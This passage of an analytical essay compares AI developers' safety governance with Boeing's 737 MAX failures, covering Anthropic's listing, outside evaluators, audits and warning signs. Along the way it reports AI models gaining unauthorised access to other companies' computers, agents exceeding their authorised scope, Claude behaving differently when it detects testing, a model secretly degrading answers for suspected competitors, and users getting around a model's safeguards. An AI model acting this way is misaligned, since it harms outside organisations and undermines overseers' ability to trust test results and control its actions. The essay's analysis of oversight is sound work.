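In 2026 Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Zhang attributes them to miscommunication with the outside firm running the tests and to badly configured test environments. The incidents resemble the door-plug blowout more than MCAS, because several people each seem to have assumed that someone else had made things safe. They happened before Anthropic had public shareholders, and there is no evidence that anyone was hurrying to please investors.

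OpenAI, which is still private, offers evidence that an AI developer can show restraint despite competition. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in part of its newest models' training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. These decisions presumably cost it sales while Anthropic was competing for the same customers.

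The training pause came after an embarrassing accident, so it is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a danger that only its engineers knew about. The shelved release is more reassuring, since internal tests prompted it. OpenAI's planned listing in 2027 should allow a better comparison. If OpenAI holds back fewer models after listing, while its managers and competitors stay the same, that would be evidence that public shareholders make a difference. Researchers already make similar before-and-after comparisons when private equity firms take companies off the stock market.

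### Inspectors, evaluators and auditors

Boeing needed the FAA's approval before an airline could fly the MAX. The Center for AI Policy complained in 2024 that AI had no equivalent, because the government's AI Safety Institute could set guidelines but couldn't make a company test anything. In November 2026, Zhang described the US government as still rejecting mandatory safety tests on the grounds that they would help China win the AI race.

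Anthropic has given six outside researchers the same access to its internal systems and safety practices as its own employees. Amodei wants other developers to accept embedded evaluators too. The outside researchers are in one respect better placed than the Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA, because those employees depended on Boeing for pay and promotion. But Anthropic offered this access voluntarily. Unless the evaluators can also delay a release, their main power is to tell people what they have seen, and only if their agreements allow it.

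The FAA had legal authority over MCAS but lacked information about it. Evaluators embedded in an AI company may see the test results but have no authority to act on them. A good system would pair these evaluators with a regulator that can act on what they find. No one has yet built this for AI, and even a regulator with the legal power to refuse approval can fail, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

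Zhang suggests extending the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires managers to assess their controls over financial reporting, and many public companies must also have an independent auditor check those controls. Under this proposal, AI developers would have to do the same for their critical safety controls, and regulators would investigate serious weaknesses. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion to expand the supply of independent AI assessments.

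An auditor can check that a company follows its procedure without knowing whether the procedure works. The inspector who signed off the rivet repair on the Alaska Airlines aircraft checked the paperwork and never looked at the plane. Accountants have centuries of experience to tell them what good books look like, whereas AI researchers are still arguing about how to test for dangerous behaviour. (Zhang doesn't raise this objection, though she accepts that no system of regulation is foolproof.)

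According to Anthropic's prospectus, Claude may change its behaviour when it detects or infers that someone is testing it, a problem that doesn't arise with an airframe. Claude also carries out some of Anthropic's safety audits, so an outside evaluator would need to check its reliability as an auditor too.

Outsiders can still catch a lot through disclosure. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page document describing its safety testing. Deep in the text, the document described a feature that made the model secretly give worse answers when it judged that someone was using it to develop a competing frontier model. Researchers found the passage within hours, and about a day later Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Outsiders discovered the feature much faster than MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals, but they found it only because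 Anthropic had written it down.

### What happens after a failure

An air crash is hard to miss. Investigators recover the flight recorders, regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type, and the manufacturer bears the financial costs for years. A visible failure doesn't guarantee a quick correction, since Boeing didn't respond adequately to the first MAX crash, but regulators around the world grounded the aircraft after the second.

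The closest AI equivalent to an aircraft grounding came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two top models, Mythos and Fable 5, the second of which had been released three days earlier. Anthropic couldn't tell its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models worldwide within hours. The government acted after reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards, and it kept its evidence classified. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said competitors' models could find them too. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal.

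A developer that runs its models on its own computers has an advantage over Boeing because it can withdraw them faster than airlines can ground a fleet. Withdrawal doesn't help with a model that anyone can download and keep, and it can't undo harm that happens before anyone notices, such as if a model helped someone build a biological weapon.

The June order is also a poor model for routine safety work. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* objects that the order applied only after release and rested on officials' reading of a trade law, whereas a planned pause would follow rules the developer had accepted in advance. A company can prepare for a known test and learn much more from it than from a shutdown whose reasons it can't examine.

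Hidden failures are the harder problem. PG&E's hook wore away for about 97 years, and each year without a fire made the inspections look adequate. Similarly, an AI developer that cut its tests and saw no change couldn't tell from its sales figures whether the tests had been unnecessary or the model had a flaw that nobody had triggered yet.

The argument that shareholders will insist on safety is also weaker when a disaster could cause more damage than the company is worth. No writer here works through the numbers, so this example is invented. Suppose a developer worth $1.8 trillion plans a release that has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and a delay costing $50 billion would remove the risk. Society should want the delay, because the expected damage is $100 billion. But shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $18 billion,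 and they would be better off without the delay.

Anthropic warned investors that it couldn't get insurance for the damages from a catastrophic incident, which suggests that such losses are more than a theoretical worry. Mowshowitz takes the point to its extreme, joking that the company's bonds and shares would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Boeing's shareholders, by contrast, survived to bear the losses from the MAX. Zhang's pension savers would push for safety against accidents on the scale of the MAX, but would have less effect on the AI disasters that people fear most.

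This is the best argument for Anthropic's legal form. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects, so its directors may count the whole $100 billion. But this duty leaves them a lot of freedom. Experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society, and Kreps thinks the test will come when public benefit is costly.

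### Amodei's promise and the prospectus

On listing day, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as safety requires in both training and deployment. In the same speech, he said the company's talent would have to go even more into "double- and triple-checking" its systems, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*.

The prospectus is much more guarded. In it, Anthropic tells investors it can't assure them that it will achieve its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. Like the other warnings, this is partly lawyers' caution. The business plan is a bigger problem for the promise. Mowshowitz reads it as depending on AI that improves AI, with Anthropic claiming it will lose to its rivals otherwise. He also thinks the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

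Amodei's promise contains no such condition. If a safety problem took Anthropic a year to solve while OpenAI kept releasing models, the promise would require Anthropic to wait, but its business plan and revised scaling policy would both give it reasons not to. Amodei may believe this won't happen because safety problems will never take long to solve. He compared the industry's progress to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and can now go 200, and suggested driving at 90, so pacing in his comparison still means going faster than before.

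Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". A coalition of AI researchers and industry figures accuses Anthropic of stepping back from its safety commitments, according to Mint's *As Anthropic IPO debuts, founders see AI accelerating medical breakthroughs, transforming lives*. The promise is also harder to check than the one Anthropic dropped in February. That earlier promise, to pause if safeguards were missing, at least implied a list of safeguards, whereas only Anthropic will know how much time it considered necessary.

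Anthropic's 2022 delay and its refusal in the military dispute make the promise more credible than it would be from a company without that record. But both came before the listing, and Anthropic had far less to lose in 2022. The promise, like Harry Stonecipher's remark about running Boeing like a business, is better evidence of what an executive intends than of what his engineers will do.

### Signs of a Boeing-like turn

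Even before a disaster, outsiders can judge whether Anthropic is changing. The signs below are drawn from what went wrong at Boeing and are not an established checklist.

| Sign | At Boeing | What to ask an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff and computing time | Boeing dispersed and cut its human factors specialists | What share of staff and compute goes to safety work each quarter? |
| Overruled objections | Colleagues explained away engineers' doubts about MCAS | How often do managers overrule evaluators, and for what reasons? |
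| Shortened tests | Boeing cut 2,000 hours of electronics testing from the MAX | Which planned tests did staff shorten or skip before a release? |
| Pay | Product safety determined about 4 percent of executives' annual bonus in 2022 | How much pay depends on revenue, share price or release dates? |
| Delayed releases | The MAX's chief engineer received stock options for keeping to the schedule | Has the company held back a model while a competitor was ahead? |

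Most of these figures are easy to misread. If a developer doubles the computing time for safety work from 10 units to 20 while its total rises from 100 to 400, it can advertise the increase even though safety's share has fallen from 10 to 5 percent. But testing needn't grow as fast as sales, and better tools might allow the same tests in less time. A falling share is still a reason to ask which tests, if any, the company has stopped running.

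A low count of overruled objections can also mislead, because a company with none may have managers who always listen or staff who have stopped objecting. Anonymous surveys of the people who run the tests would help distinguish the two, particularly if an outside group asked the same questions every year. Boeing's survey of its authorised representatives found signs of undue pressure in 2016, but the public learned of it only after the crashes.

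Whistleblowers often notice changes before they show up in statistics. John Barnett, a former Boeing quality manager who first spoke publicly in 2019, said after the door-plug blowout that he had seen "inspection steps being removed" and problems ignored, according to On Point's *Whistleblowers, an executive shakeup, and the future of Boeing* (2024). He was in a legal dispute with the company, so his claims needed checking. The same caution applies to people who leave AI developers, but if several departing testers independently described the same skipped step, their accounts would be hard to dismiss.

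Release dates may be especially informative now that Anthropic reports results every quarter. Gates writes in *Boeing's long fall, and how it might recover* that Boeing pulled forward customers' cash advances to help it beat Wall Street's projections. A developer might do something similar by releasing a model just before a quarter ends. If Anthropic's releases started to cluster there, and it tested those models for less time than others, outsiders would have reason to suspect that it was scheduling releases to suit the stock market.

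*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* names three findings that would change its author's mind about Anthropic. The first is a charter that preserves the trust's majority on the board and explicitly reserves the power to halt development. The second is a new scaling policy with limits that an outsider could verify. The third, which would impress the author most, is that Anthropic, once listed, delayed or stopped something important and told its shareholders why. Under the prospectus, the trust keeps its majority, which satisfies part of the first. The third will take longer to judge, since Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks at the end of November 2026.
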